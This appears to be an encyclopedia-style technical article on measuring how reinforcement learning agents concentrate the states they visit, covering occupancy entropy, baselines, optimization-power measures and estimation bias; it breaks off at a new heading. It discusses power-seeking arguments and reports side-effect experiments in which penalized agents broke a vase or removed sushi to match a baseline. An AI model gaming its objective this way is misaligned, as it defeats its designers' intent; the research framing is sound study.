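# Measuring how strongly reinforcement learning agents narrow the states they visit

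## What it means for an agent to narrow the states it visits

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A trained agent often ends up in only a few of the situations, or states, it could have reached. For instance, a simulated forager may settle beside one food source and ignore the rest of its world. Researchers measure this narrowing by computing the entropy of the states an agent visits, which is low when the visits are concentrated in a few states. They also estimate how much the agent's actions influence what happens later, and test how well a supposed goal predicts its behaviour. These methods come largely from information theory, and researchers use them to study exploration, curiosity and the safety of capable AI agents.

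### States, policies and occupancy

A single agent on a ring of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7 clockwise, is enough to illustrate the terms.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. On the ring, the state is the cell where the agent stands, so there are eight states. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. Here, the agent can step clockwise, step anticlockwise, or stay. It starts in each cell with probability 1/8.

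A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to pick an action in each state. For example, a policy could take each action with probability 1/3 in every state, or always step clockwise. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each time step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Suppose the reward is 1 in cell 0 and 0 in every other cell. An agent that starts in cell 3, walks straight to cell 0 and stays there spends the first three of ten time steps in cells 3, 2 and 1, so its total reward is 7.

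A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the distribution of starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history does not affect the probability of the next state once the current state and action are given. For example, a clockwise step from cell 3 leads to cell 4 with probability 1, however the agent reached cell 3.

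The *occupancy distribution* is the share of time an agent spends in each state, over a stated set of starts and a stated horizon. The plainest version averages over a fixed number of steps $T$, as Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, do:

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Take the policy that walks to cell 0 by the shortest way and stays (from cell 4, where both ways are equally short, let it go clockwise). The average start lies two steps from cell 0, so over ten time steps cell 0 gets a share of 0.8. Much of the theory uses a discounted version instead, among it Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*:

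$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. For the same policy, cell 0 has a share of 0.82 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.98 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

*Shannon entropy* turns a distribution into a single number for how spread out it is:

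$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s)$$

With the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. Eight equally frequent cells give 3 bits, two equally frequent cells give 1 bit, and a single cell gives 0. No distribution over eight cells has more than 3 bits, since entropy is largest when all shares are equal. It often helps to read the number backwards: an entropy of $H$ bits is as much spread as $2^H$ equally frequent states would have. (Some papers use the natural logarithm and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

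The main quantity in what follows is occupancy entropy, the entropy of the occupancy distribution, which is hard to interpret without knowing the horizon. The policy that walks to cell 0 has an occupancy entropy of 1.18 bits at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.19 bits at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the value tends to 0 as the horizon grows. These values differ because a shorter horizon gives more weight to the walk, not because the agent has changed.

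Occupancy entropy is also easy to confuse with policy entropy, which is the randomness of the agent's choice of action in a given state. Nedergaard and Morales Araya (2026) warn against this in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, because a popular family of training methods rewards policy entropy under a very similar name. An agent that always steps clockwise has a policy entropy of 0 bits but an occupancy entropy of 3 bits.

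In less contrived worlds too, agents with similarly varied actions can differ in how widely they travel. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated foragers on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. One agent followed the maximum occupancy principle, acting to keep its future actions as varied as possible. Another followed active inference, a theory on which agents seek preferred states and informative observations. At one setting, the two agents had similar policy entropy and comparable lifespans, but the maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for the active-inference agent.

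The last of the basic terms is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and the next state $S'$ it is

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

An agent in cell 3 that chooses evenly among its three actions is equally likely to land in cell 2, 3 or 4. The action determines the cell, so the mutual information between the action and the next cell is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. If every action moved the agent to cell 2, the mutual information would be 0.

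### Why people want the measurement

Much of the interest in narrowing comes from attempts to define optimization, and two accounts treat narrowing as its visible sign. In Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an optimizer steers the world into outcomes that rank high in its preferences, and the strength of the optimization, in bits, depends on how small a target it hits within the space of possible outcomes. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defines an optimizing system without referring to preferences, as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way.

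*Defining optimization*, a web page by the research group Dovetail, says that powerful AI is dangerous because it can strongly optimize its environment. The group therefore wants methods to detect optimization in a system and estimate its strength, robustness and target. Occupancy entropy is an attractive candidate because an observer can compute it from a log of visited states, without knowing the agent's goal or examining its internals. Relying only on this log is also a weakness, as the ring example will show.

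The other motive is the worry that capable agents may seek power. Tarsney (2025) examines this worry in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so we might expect an agent to pursue them even if we knew nothing about its goals. Tarsney suggests that most or all of these are forms of power-seeking. He finds some truth in the claim that agents will seek power by default, but doubts how useful it is for prediction, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

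Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He points out that an agent that would benefit from power will not necessarily pursue it at the expense of everything else, just as he would benefit from money but does not rob banks. He argues that the leading arguments, including the theorems on power-seeking, do not justify moving from the claim that power would help an agent to one strong enough to support fears of catastrophe.

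This is partly a dispute about what agents will do, so measurements should help. However, the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, describes the science of evaluating the capabilities and propensities of the most advanced systems as "not fully mature".

### Few states visited, many states within reach

The two motives are in tension, because a strong optimizer ends up in few states, while a powerful position is one from which an agent can reach many. Low occupancy entropy in a trained agent could be read as a sign of strong optimization or as a sign that the agent has given up its options, and it is not obvious which reading should be more worrying.

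Researchers have trained agents to push much the same quantity in opposite directions. Hazan and colleagues look for the policy with the highest occupancy entropy, because an agent without a task benefits from seeing as much of its environment as it can. Rhinehart and colleagues train agents to lower the entropy of the states they visit, as estimated by a learned world model, because an agent that can stop its surroundings from changing has gained control over them. In one of their tests, two particles drift around a room until the agent comes near and stops them, and the room next door is empty. Their agent sought out the particles and stopped them. A comparison agent, whose only objective was to make its own observations unsurprising, often stayed in the empty room, where its observations were steady but it had no control over the moving particles.

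An agent that always looks for options can still visit a narrow range of states. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, simulated foraging agents in a world of four rooms with a food source in each. One type of agent moved towards states with high empowerment, which is roughly the most information its actions could carry about later states. It favoured spots from which it could reach many others, such as the middle of a room. When its energy ran low, it went to the food and then returned to the middle. It kept repeating this cycle, so it saw only a small part of the arena.

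That narrowness may be partly because the agent looked only five steps ahead. The empowerment agent of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had the same lookahead and also stayed near one food source. They note that a ten-step lookahead would have reached the other source but required too much computation.

Their active-inference agent gives the clearest numbers. As they turned up the setting that makes its choices less random, the entropy of its visits to the 25 cells fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, or from about 3.9 bits to 1.0. This is equivalent to going from visiting about fifteen cells equally often to visiting two. Over the same range the agent lived longer and longer. Narrowing was not necessary for a long life in this world, however, because the maximum-occupancy agent combined a long life with a wide occupancy that no setting of the active-inference agent matched.

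The tension eases, but does not disappear, once we distinguish between the states an agent visits and those it could bring about from its current state. Occupancy entropy depends on the former and power, on most accounts, depends on the latter. An agent that stays in cell 0 of the ring forever visits one state, though it could reach all eight within four steps. An agent with low occupancy entropy can therefore have a great deal of power or none. Timing also complicates the comparison, because an agent may gain options early in a run so that it can reach a small target later, and an occupancy distribution over the whole run combines the two phases.

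### Four systems on a ring

Four systems on the ring illustrate the difficulty precisely. They all have the same eight cells, three actions and uniformly random start.

| System | What happens | Long-run occupancy | Occupancy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanderer | The agent picks each action with probability 1/3 | 1/8 in every cell | 3 bits |
| Seeker | The agent takes the shortest way to cell 0 and stays there | All in cell 0 | 0 bits |
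| Patroller | The agent steps clockwise forever | 1/8 in every cell | 3 bits |
| Drain | The floor carries the agent to cell 0 by the shortest way, whatever action it picks | All in cell 0 | 0 bits |

In the first three systems the floor is ordinary and the actions work as described, so any difference between them comes from the policy. In the drain the actions have no effect, so every policy gives the same result.

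The seeker and the drain have the same occupancy entropy, even though the seeker steers itself to cell 0 and the agent in the drain would end up there if it did nothing. Changing the horizon does not distinguish them. If the drain's floor, like the seeker, goes clockwise from cell 4, the two produce the same paths from the same starts, so both have an entropy of 1.18 bits at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.19 bits at $\gamma = 0.99$.

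Yudkowsky remarks, about a similar case, that a coin that always lands heads gives no reason to talk about what the coin wants. Flint defines optimization more broadly, counting a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system and a ball with a robot that pushes it over obstacles as a more robust one. On either view, the ball alone differs from the ball with the robot, but the entropy of the final resting places does not measure that difference.

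Drains are common in simulations because agents can die. In the four-room world of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent with no energy left cannot move, and an agent that acted at random starved before seeing much of the arena. If we kept counting time steps after its death, that run would show sharply concentrated occupancy because the agent was incompetent at staying alive.

The patroller and the wanderer also share a value, this time at the top of the scale. From a uniformly random start, each is equally likely to be in any cell at any moment, so their occupancy distributions agree at every horizon. But the patroller's current position determines where it will be a thousand steps later, whereas the wanderer's position is uncertain after just one step. The two agents differ only in the order of their visits, which an occupancy distribution does not record.

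This pattern also appears in simulated agents. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put a reward-maximizing "mouse" in a world with a pursuing "cat", and the mouse drew the cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food. With some settings, 90% of the mouse's circuits were clockwise.

Occupancy entropy misses two distinctions that a sound measurement must make. It does not distinguish an agent that narrows its states through its own actions from an environment that would have narrowed them anyway. It also does not separate an agent that repeats a fixed course from one that follows no course.

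## Choosing the states, the baseline and the unit

An occupancy entropy of 1 bit might be remarkable in one environment and unavoidable in another, so the informative quantity is a difference. The *entropy reduction against baseline* is the occupancy entropy under a *baseline policy*, usually one that acts at random or does nothing, minus the occupancy entropy under the agent:

$$\Delta H = H(d_{\text{baseline}}) - H(d_\pi)$$

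With the wanderer as the baseline, the seeker's long-run reduction is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. That number depends on five decisions: which variables make up the state, how finely to divide them, where the runs start, how long they last, and which policy serves as the baseline. Each decision can change the result even if the agent's behaviour stays the same, and several can reverse the sign of the result. A researcher who made these decisions after seeing the data could get almost any answer, so it is better to make them beforehand.

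### Which variables count, and how finely

Suppose a finer map of the ring divides every cell except cell 0 into four sub-cells, and an agent in a divided cell is equally likely to be in any of the four. The wanderer still spends 1/8 of its time in cell 0, but now spends 1/32 in each of 28 sub-cells. Its entropy is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 3 + 28\cdot\tfrac{1}{32}\cdot 5 = 4.75 \text{ bits}$$

The seeker still has 0 bits, so its reduction has risen from 3 bits to 4.75 without any change in what it does. Other maps give other answers:

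| How the map divides the ring | Wanderer (bits) | Seeker (bits) | Reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cells | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Four sub-cells in every cell except cell 0 | 4.75 | 0 | 4.75 |
| Four sub-cells in every cell | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Four sub-cells in cell 0 only | 3.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Sixteen sub-cells in cell 0 only | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Two states, cell 0 and everywhere else | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |

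Dividing a cell into $k$ equally likely parts adds $\log_2 k$ bits to the entropy, multiplied by the share of time spent in that cell. Dividing places that only the baseline visits therefore inflates the reduction, while dividing the place where the agent ends up shrinks it. If cell 0 is divided into sixteen sub-cells, the seeker appears to have spread out. Dividing every cell equally leaves the reduction at 3 bits, but what counts as equal is only obvious on a map as regular as this one.

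Smaldino (2015), in *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?*, ran into the same problem with a simulated robot that learned to move around a small arena. He ran each of the eight policies it passed through for 200 moves without further learning, and computed the entropy of its states, actions and rewards. The rewards varied continuously, so he had to sort them into bins. When the robot adopted its fifth policy, the entropy of the rewards fell if he used two bins, for zero and positive rewards, but rose sharply if he used eleven. It rose because the robot was making more long forward runs, which earned large rewards that had not occurred before.

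One precaution is to repeat the calculation with different bins. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) does this for a simulated mechanical system with two angles and two angular velocities, using fine bins with long time windows, then coarse bins with short windows. This is a useful check, but it changes the bins and the windows together. Varying them one at a time would show which was responsible for any disagreement.

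The choice of variables matters at least as much, because narrowing is always relative to the variables someone has chosen to look at. Some variables have to be left out for a physical reason. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky considers a switch in an unknown position. Forcing it to 1 removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, but the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit of entropy to go somewhere else, such as into waste heat. A description that included the heat would show no overall narrowing.

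In practice, researchers choose a handful of state variables. Hazan and colleagues divided the two state variables of a simulated pendulum into an 8-by-8 grid and those of a car in a valley into a 10-by-9 grid, which caps the entropy at 6 and 6.5 bits respectively. For a four-legged robot with 29 state variables, they reduced the state to seven dimensions before binning it. In some tests, *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, 2020) counts only an agent's position in the plane, or only the positions of a robot hand's fingertips. Such choices are sensible, but if the state were position alone, a robot that had learned to hold its body rigid while roaming widely would look unconstrained.

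States with similar raw coordinates can also be far apart in the environment. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of two points on either side of a wall, which may be a long walk apart. One response is to measure entropy in a learned representation. *Behavior From the Void* (2021) does this with a neural network trained on the observations that the agent's own policy produces. This works well enough for encouraging exploration, but it makes agents hard to compare, because representations learned from different experience may have different scales.

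### States that vary continuously

Positions and speeds do not come in cells. For a continuous variable with probability density $f$, the usual substitute for Shannon entropy is *differential entropy*:

$$h(f) = -\int f(x)\log_2 f(x)\,dx$$

This formula has the same form, but it uses a density, which has units, so the entropy depends on the unit chosen. If a robot is equally likely to be anywhere along a two-metre track, the density is 1/2 per metre and the differential entropy is 1 bit. In centimetres, the density is 1/200 and the entropy is 7.6 bits. On a half-metre track, measured in metres, the entropy is −1 bit, so it can no longer be converted into a number of equally frequent states.

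A change of units does no harm to an entropy reduction, because it adds the same constant to both terms. A change to a curved scale does. If $y = g(x)$, then

$$h(Y) = h(X) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 |g'(X)|\right]$$

and the last term depends on where the agent spends its time. Take a robot of 2 kilograms whose speed under the baseline is spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre per second. After training, its speed is spread evenly between 0 and 0.25. Measured by speed, the entropy reduction is 2 bits. The robot's kinetic energy in joules is the square of its speed, and measured by energy the reduction is 4 bits. Had training confined the speed to between 0.75 and 1 instead, the reduction would again be 2 bits by speed, but only 0.75 by energy. Nothing in the formula says whether speed or energy is the right variable.

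A different quantity avoids much of this trouble. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution $q$ is from another, $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence of the slow robot from its baseline is 2 bits on either scale. The divergence of the seeker from the wanderer is 3 bits on all six maps of the ring, because dividing a cell changes both distributions by the same factor. A finer map can raise the divergence, but only if the agents distribute their visits differently within a cell. However, divergence does not measure narrowing as such, because an agent that visits as many states as its baseline, but different ones, also has a large divergence.

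### Where runs start and how long they last

The wanderer's 3 bits depend on the uniformly random start, for which the reduction is 1.75 bits. Suppose instead that every run starts in cell 0 and lasts ten time steps, counting the first. The wanderer does not have time to spread out evenly, and its occupancy entropy is 2.68 bits. The seeker stays in cell 0 and has 0 bits, so the reduction is 2.68 bits. If every run starts in cell 4, the wanderer still has 2.68 bits by symmetry, but the seeker spends four time steps on the way to cell 0 and has 1.77 bits, so the reduction is 0.91 bits. The reduction is largest when the seeker starts in cell 0 and smallest when it starts in cell 4, the cell furthest away.

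Over a long horizon all three values approach 3 bits, but many environments are too large for a random agent to cover in a practical number of steps. *Exploring Unknown States with Action Balance* (2020) reports that a random agent in a grid world tends to stay near its starting point. A short horizon therefore makes the baseline look narrow too. Mutti and colleagues treat the horizon as a deliberate choice, with a longer one allowing an exploring agent to cover more states and a shorter one requiring it to cover them quickly.

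Another choice is whether to average over starts before or after computing the entropy. For an agent on the ring that never moves, pooling its uniformly random starts gives a uniform occupancy distribution and an entropy of 3 bits, which describes the population of runs. Computing the entropy separately for each start and then averaging gives 0 bits, which describes a typical run.

When an agent could be in one of several environments, its occupancy entropy also depends on whether occupancy is averaged across them first. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent with two actions and two final states. TEST leads to the first final state in one possible world and to the second in the other, so it reveals which world the agent is in. RANDOM leads to either final state with probability 1/2 in both worlds, so it reveals nothing about the world. The paper computes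 entropy separately in each world, which gives RANDOM the higher score. Averaging the occupancy over two equally likely worlds first would give both actions the same entropy.

### What the agent is compared with

A uniformly random policy is the most common baseline for behavior without steering, but in some environments random actions still push the agent strongly toward particular states. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) plots 100,000 states visited by random exploration for each of three simulated running robots. Coverage was poor, and the robots spent much of the time fallen over. An agent that had learned to run could easily have a negative entropy reduction against that baseline, because staying upright lets it reach states that a fallen robot never reaches.

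The main alternative baseline is an inactive agent, which always stays put. On the ring, it has the same 3 bits of entropy as the wanderer when starts are uniformly random. If every ten-step run starts in cell 4, the inactive agent has 0 bits, and the seeker's reduction is 0.91 bits against the wanderer but −1.77 bits against the inactive agent. The signs differ because the seeker's states are more concentrated than the wanderer's but less concentrated than the inactive agent's.

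Researchers who study side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes while doing its task, have examined baselines most thoroughly. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) trained agents with a penalty for moving the world away from a baseline, and varied the baseline. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, penalties based on lost options led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it counted as a change from that state. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, several versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase breaks in that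 baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoided both problems.

These experiments concern training penalties, but the baseline also matters for measurement because it determines which changes are attributed to the agent. The drain shows 3 bits of narrowing relative to its starting distribution, but none relative to what it does to an inactive agent.

Using inaction as the baseline also has problems. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also argues that inaction is not always safe. A driver's entropy reduction relative to crashed cars would be hard to interpret, for the same reason as with the fallen robots.

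In a random environment, inaction also has no single outcome. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built *SafeLife 1.0*, a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live and die by simple rules whether or not an agent is present. They ran the board without the agent and sampled 1,000 states, using the distribution of those states as the baseline. In boards with random elements, two such baselines still differed by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. Comparing two baselines from the same board is an easy way to find out how small a reduction is worth reporting.

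### Counting bits of optimization

Everything so far concerns how concentrated an agent's states are. Yudkowsky's measure, which *Measuring Optimization Power* sets out, also requires a preference ordering, that is, a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. For an achieved outcome $x$, it counts the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good and takes minus the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

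Suppose the cells of the ring are ranked in order from cell 0, the best, to cell 7, the worst. An agent that ends in cell 0 has reached the best of eight outcomes and scores $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits. The second best scores $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits, the fourth best scores 1, and the worst scores 0. Ties lower the score. If preference depended only on distance from cell 0, cells 1 and 7 would be equally good, and reaching either would score $\log_2(8/3)$, or about 1.42 bits. In an earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that 20 bits corresponds to hitting a one-in-a-million target.

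Counting outcomes assumes that they would all be equally likely without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, so the score becomes minus the logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well as the actual outcome. The score therefore again depends on the choice of baseline. If the default is what happens to an inactive agent, the seeker scores 3 bits on an ordinary floor, and the agent in the drain scores 0.

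One objection is that equally easy acts can score very differently. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits. Tasks of unequal difficulty can also score the same. In a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, a commenter compares subtracting two numbers with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. If the tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, they score the same, although the second is far harder in general.

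Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He separates what a process achieves from how efficiently it does so, and in *Optimization* he suggests measuring intelligence by dividing the bits by the resources used. That seems reasonable, but it means that the bits alone describe an outcome in its setting rather than the agent's ability, so an agent can have enormous optimization power by pressing a button that somebody else built.

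Another weakness appears when outcomes are uncertain and the score is extended in the natural way, by averaging the bits over the outcomes an agent might get. Scored this way against its own distribution, the wanderer gets 1.09 bits, even though it is no better than the default. The average can also favour the worse of two options. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. An even chance of the best and the worst scores 0.79 bits, while getting the middle one for certain scores only 0.58, even though the first option is worth 2 on average and the second is worth 3.

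A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* compares an agent that gets the best or the third-best outcome with equal probability to one that nearly always gets the second best. We can't tell from the ranking alone which agent has done better.

### Six requirements and what they leave

The obvious repair is to use a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that an agent prefers the gamble with the highest average. These numbers work like temperatures, in that the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. A measure of optimization should therefore not depend on either. Starting from this idea, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, listed six formal requirements. The measure takes in a default distribution $p$, an achieved distribution $p_a$ and a utility function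 $u$, and should satisfy:

1. *Continuity.* Small changes in any of the three lead to small changes in the measure.
2. *Invariance under positive scaling.* Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. *Invariance under translation.* Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* If the agent does exactly as well on average as the default, it scores 0.
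5. *Strict monotonicity.* Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. *Convex-linearity.* If an agent tosses a coin to decide between two ways of acting, its score is the average of the two scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

They add an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should provide information that expected utility does not. Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the rest.

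Their main result is that a measure satisfies all six requirements exactly when it is the expected value, under $p_a$, of some version of the original utility function, with the zero point set so that the default averages 0. The proof is short. Convex-linearity forces the measure to be an average of scores for single outcomes. Monotonicity forces those scores to rank all gambles just as $u$ does, and the theorem behind utility functions says that only a shifted and rescaled copy of $u$ can do that. One example is

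$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[u]}{u(x_1)-u(x_2)}$$

for two fixed outcomes $x_1$ and $x_2$. If cell 0 has utility 1 and every other cell has 0, the seeker scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 in the long run. This is a perfectly good number, but it is just the improvement in expected utility.

mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result moderately strong evidence against an interesting measure. It does not quite rule one out, because the size of the unit may depend on $p$ and $u$ in some subtle way that nobody has thought of.

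*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by making optimizing power an input. It defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a starting distribution, a value function and a power $k$, and returns a new distribution. At $k=0$ the distribution stays the same, expected value never falls as $k$ grows, and in the limit all the probability moves to the most valuable states. The paper's main example multiplies the probability of each state $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$, where $g(x)$ is its value, and rescales the total to 1. On the ring, with value 1 in cell 0 and 0 elsewhere, cell 0 has probability 1/2 at $k = 1.95$ and 0.95 at $k = 5$. The definition is useful for reasoning about ever stronger optimizers, but $k$ is not a unit for comparing real ones. In the main example, doubling every value halves the $k$ needed to reach the same distribution,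 and the definition also allows an optimizer that jumps to the best state at any $k$ above 0.

### Garrabrant's alternative

If one of the six requirements has to go, the last is the least painful to lose. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel present a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five. It starts from a notion of disturbance that has nothing to do with goals, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the default to a new distribution. The amount of optimization is then the least disturbance that would have been enough to do at least as well:

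$$\mathrm{OP}^{+} = \min_{p' :\ \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')$$

Disturbance that brings no improvement adds nothing to the score. When an agent does worse than the default, a second term penalizes it by the least disturbance needed to restore a result as good as the default's.

With two outcomes the minimum is easy to find. Let success mean being in cell 0, with a default probability of 1/8, and let the agent succeed with probability $q$ of at least 1/8. The closest distribution that is at least as good is the achieved one itself, so

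$$\mathrm{OP}^{+} = \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\frac{1/8}{q} + \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\frac{7/8}{1-q}$$

| Probability of success $q$ | Gain in expected utility | Yudkowsky's measure, averaged (bits) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 (the default) | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 7/8 | 0.75 | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.865 | 2.97 | 5.27 |
| 0.999 | 0.874 | 3.00 | 8.18 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 3 | infinite |

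The table also shows that the score is not convex-linear. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the default and a policy with $q = 7/8$ succeeds half the time and scores 0.46 bits, but the average of the two policies' scores is 1.05 bits.

The last three rows are a bigger problem for anyone applying the measure. Going from 99% success to 99.9% adds almost nothing to expected utility but nearly three bits to the score, and the score is infinite when success is certain. An agent that succeeds in all of a hundred trials might have a true success rate of 0.99 or of 1, so its score could be anything from about 5 bits upwards. Extreme reliability might deserve this much weight for some purposes, such as evaluating a safety-critical system, but measuring it would take an enormous number of runs.

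### Narrow in the wrong place

All of these measures need a preference over states, which an entropy reduction lacks. An agent meant to reach cell 0 might, because its training went wrong, walk to cell 4 and stay there. Its long-run occupancy entropy is 0 bits and its reduction against the wanderer is 3 bits, the same as the seeker's. If preference depends on closeness to cell 0, cell 4 is the worst outcome, and Yudkowsky's measure gives the agent 0 bits. With the utilities used above, the agent's gain in expected utility is −0.125, and Garrabrant's measure gives it −0.19 bits.

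Entropy reduction does not take into account which states are better, so it cannot distinguish an agent that has reached its goal from one that is stuck. It can also be small for an agent that succeeds completely. If cells 0 to 3 were tied for best, an agent could move freely among them, always have the best possible outcome, and show a reduction of only 1 bit.

Flint's definition of an optimizing system also makes no reference to preferences, but it depends on whether the system returns to its target after a disturbance, which a table of visit frequencies does not record. The alternative is to supply a goal and test how well it explains the agent's behavior. Such tests, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, again depend on which variables the researcher allows in the goal.

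## Estimating occupancy entropy and what it has shown in trained agents

Outside toy examples, researchers don't know an agent's occupancy distribution exactly, so they have to estimate its entropy from a log of the states visited over some number of runs. The estimate can be too high or too low, depending on the method, and some of the errors look just like narrowing.

### Counting visits

The simplest way to estimate occupancy entropy is to count visits. If an agent makes $N$ visits, $n_s$ of them to state $s$, the estimated share for that state is $\hat d(s) = n_s/N$, and putting these shares into the entropy formula gives the estimate. Hazan and colleagues estimate discounted occupancy in a similar way. They run the policy many times, find the share of runs in each state at each time step, and average those shares over time, giving later steps less weight.

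Estimates made this way are too low on average. Take 20 independent observations of the wanderer. Its true shares are all 1/8, but by chance some cells will get four visits and others one, and any unevenness lowers the entropy. For $K$ states in general, expanding the entropy to second order around the true shares gives, in nats,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] \approx H - \sum_s \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat d(s))}{2\,d(s)} = H - \sum_s \frac{1-d(s)}{2N} = H - \frac{K-1}{2N}$$

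With $K = 8$ and $N = 20$, the approximate shortfall is 0.175 nats, or about 0.25 bits. Averaging the estimate over every possible set of 20 visits gives 2.72 bits, so the exact shortfall is 0.28 bits and the approximation is decent even with this little data. A common correction adds $(K-1)/(2N)$ back to the estimate, but this requires knowing how many states the agent could visit.

The bias does not cancel in an entropy reduction. A seeker that has settled in cell 0 has an estimated entropy of exactly 0 however short the log is, so with 20 visits from each agent the reduction averages 2.72 bits instead of 3. Logs of unequal length are worse because they can show narrowing that does not exist. Comparing 10,000 visits by the wanderer with 20 visits by an identical second wanderer would give an average reduction of 0.28 bits. Using equally long logs removes that error.

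The problem is much more serious in large state spaces. Hazan and colleagues binned their four-legged robot's states into about 194 million cells and estimated occupancy from ten runs of 10,000 steps each. An entropy estimate based on counts of 100,000 visits cannot exceed $\log_2 100{,}000$, or 16.6 bits, while a uniform distribution over all the cells would have 27.5 bits. This limit may do little harm in training, where the counts are mainly used to identify rare states, but the absolute entropy estimate could be far too low.

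The formula also assumes that visits are independent, and successive visits in a run are not. The wanderer is never more than one cell from where it was a step ago, so unevenness in its visits takes a while to even out. For a long run of the wanderer, the $K-1 = 7$ in the formula becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{7}\frac{1+\lambda_k}{1-\lambda_k} = 24.5, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1+2\cos(2\pi k/8)}{3}$$

where each $\lambda_k$ is the fraction of one pattern of unevenness that survives a step. The bias is therefore 3.5 times as large. Two hundred steps of a single run are worth about 57 independent visits, and the estimate falls short by about 0.09 bits instead of 0.025.

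Correlation between steps can also make the estimate more accurate. In 200 steps the patroller completes exactly 25 laps, so it visits every cell equally often and the estimate is exactly 3 bits, the correct value. Since the size of the effect depends on the policy, no single correction suits both agents in a comparison. It is safer to collect many separate runs and calculate the margin of error using the run, rather than the step, as the unit.

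### Estimates for continuous states

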